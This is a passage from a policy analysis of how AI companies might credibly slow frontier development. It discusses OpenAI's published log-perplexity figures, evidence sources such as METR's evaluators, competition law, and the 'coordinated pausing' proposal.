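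These promises are modest, but their dates make them unusually easy to check. If a company misses them, its rivals will have an early reason to doubt its larger promises, though meeting them will show only that it keeps its word when doing so requires little sacrifice. None of the dates concerns the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

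### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

The best public evidence of how fast a company was progressing came from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

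OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If OpenAI used the natural logarithm, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gave a probability of about 37% to the token that actually came next, and 0.76 means about 47%.

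In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

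Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He reports that one of OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade, at a value of about 0.76, and he expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he can't say which. At the recent rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

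The speed-up makes late reporting much more dangerous. If a rival publishes its figures six months late and the latest one is 0.76, the rival could already be at 0.68. Anyone who waited for the published figure before reacting would then learn too late that the rival had passed a limit of 0.70.

The measure has serious weaknesses. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining. OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously through later stages of training. A rival that relied on this figure would have thought OpenAI had made almost no progress. Companies also use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an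 artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample is small.

Other developers had not released comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The disclosure might have made them less willing to hold back, since it showed that a leading competitor had accelerated sharply. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about capabilities raised the risk. The acceleration began months before Altman agreed in September that developers should slow down, so it isn't evidence that he failed to act on that view. The figures do give rivals a baseline, and if OpenAI keeps publishing them, rivals can see whether its pace slows.

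### Careful development and slower development

A company can follow every safety procedure it has announced and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Safety cases and monitoring take time and money, as Altman has pointed out, so they can slow development. But a rival can't tell from a favourable safety report how much they have slowed it.

Suppose developer A thinks there is a 60% chance that developer B is showing restraint, and an evaluator then confirms that B follows its safety practices. If 90% of restrained developers would get such a report, but so would 80% of racing ones, A's estimate should rise only to 63%, still below the belief threshold of two-thirds. A favourable report on B's rate of progress would instead raise the estimate from 60% to 87%, if 90% of restrained developers but only 20% of racing ones would get one. Most of the evidence available by early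 December was more like the safety report, in that it did little to distinguish restraint from racing.

| Source of evidence | What it shows | Who sees it | How late | What it cannot show | Belief it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter, the essays and the replies | Who publicly favours slowing down | Everyone | At once | What a company will do | Whether a rival would like joint restraint |
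| METR's risk report | Risks and trends at the participating companies | Everyone, once the companies approve the details | Periodic, after review | What the companies withheld | How dangerous the competition has become |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Whether Anthropic follows its stated practices | The team, then its readers | After assessment and any redactions | Architecture, and speed if Anthropic treats the details as secret | Whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises |
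| OpenAI's four assessors | How well selected models and safeguards behave | The assessors and OpenAI, then readers of any reports | Months in Apollo's case | Anything outside the agreed scope | Whether OpenAI is careful |
| The Accord's deadlines | Whether a company has set up its oversight | Officials, and the public where companies announce it | At the end of December and January | Whether the oversight works, or how fast models improve | Whether a rival keeps easy promises |
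| OpenAI's log-perplexity | How fast its pretraining improves | Everyone | About nine months after the acceleration began | Later training, plans, and other companies' progress | How fast OpenAI is advancing |
| Model releases | What a released model can do | Everyone | Often months after training | Better models still inside the company | How far a rival had got |

None of these sources directly shows whether a company would slow down if its rivals did. The July letter and the essays come closest, but they are also the easiest for an insincere company to produce. A company could give better evidence by letting an evaluator publish its planned training schedule and the conditions under which it would delay each step, but it would then have to reveal some of what Anthropic now treats as a trade secret.

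### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful labs in one country set the standards and speed for everyone. Alberto lists a harsher reaction, that the essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's IPO. Amodei gave such critics some support by writing that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. In his November essay, he replied that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has done this only sometimes.

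Whether a limit favours the leaders depends partly on what it limits. A limit on how fast companies may improve keeps the followers behind for as long as it lasts, whereas a limit on the level any company may reach stops the leaders first and lets the others catch up. Pachocki's proposal is mainly of the second type, so it would bind OpenAI before most of its competitors. That answers part of Gomez's objection, though the leaders would still have written the rules.

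### Governments that want speed

Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, telling people that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude the country from global governance. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

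Amodei proposes slowing AI development in the US while making it harder for China to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against the theft of models. If this works, American developers can hold back for longer without being overtaken. But it also gives Chinese developers a reason to see the slowdown as part of a plan to beat them, which is how the Global Times described it, and this can make restraint between the two countries less likely.

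For agreements with China, Amodei starts with bans on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a full pause hardest. In his November essay he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. The two countries could use it to report accidents, but it wouldn't reveal how fast either was developing AI.

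He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. In the running example, a milder slowdown might raise the payoff of a developer that holds back alone from 0 to 1, which would lower the belief threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. But a milder slowdown probably also prevents fewer disasters. If that lowers the payoff from joint restraint from 4 to 3.5, the threshold returns to 2/3.

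### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit their output. An agreement to develop products more slowly could break the same rule, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

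Both can be right, because they largely address different steps. A company can admit evaluators, publish its perplexity figures or delay its next training run without asking anyone. The legal danger starts when it promises a competitor that it will slow down if the competitor does too. The Accord is a voluntary agreement, not a law, so it presumably doesn't protect signatories who use their regular meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI.

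Restraint that rests only on shared expectations has some legal advantage, because competition law is aimed at agreements and American courts don't treat similar conduct alone as proof of one. If each developer slows down because it has seen public evidence that the others have, there may be no agreement to prohibit. But the methods that make such restraint more reliable, such as private talks about plans or agreed punishments for cheating, are the ones competition authorities look for in cartels. Publishing data is probably safer than exchanging it privately, but a public invitation to agree on limits may still carry some risk.

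Gomez opposes solving the problem with a waiver, arguing that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. Legislation of the kind Amodei proposed in November would avoid that objection, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on a limit if a government set one.

### Coordinated pausing as an earlier design

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed a more definite arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

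1. Developers or others test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Development resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

Unlike the pledges of 2026, the scheme makes a particular event the signal for everyone to stop. In the running example, a developer that discovers a danger and stops alone gets 0 if its rival races. Under the scheme, the rival also stops after the discovery, and both get 4. Each still has to believe that the other will respond to the notice as promised, but neither has to guess when the other will consider the danger great enough to stop.

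Alaga and Schuett considered four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, submit to a single auditor that tests all their models, or have a legal duty to pause. Parts of each were visible in 2026. METR's presence in two leading companies resembles an early shared auditor, and Amodei's November proposals resemble the legal version. Pachocki's limits are closer to an agreement, except that each developer would stop when it reached a certain level and would not have to stop when a rival's model failed a test. Alaga and Schuett also called competition law a major obstacle, three years before Amodei and Gomez disagreed about waivers.

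A developer that wanted to avoid pausing could undermine such a scheme by postponing the test or concealing a failure. Embedded evaluators could make both harder if their contracts let them report a failed test to other developers immediately. Apollo's agreement instead provides for two public reports and lets OpenAI request redactions before publication. A team that found something alarming in its first month might therefore be unable to tell OpenAI's rivals in time for a joint pause to help.
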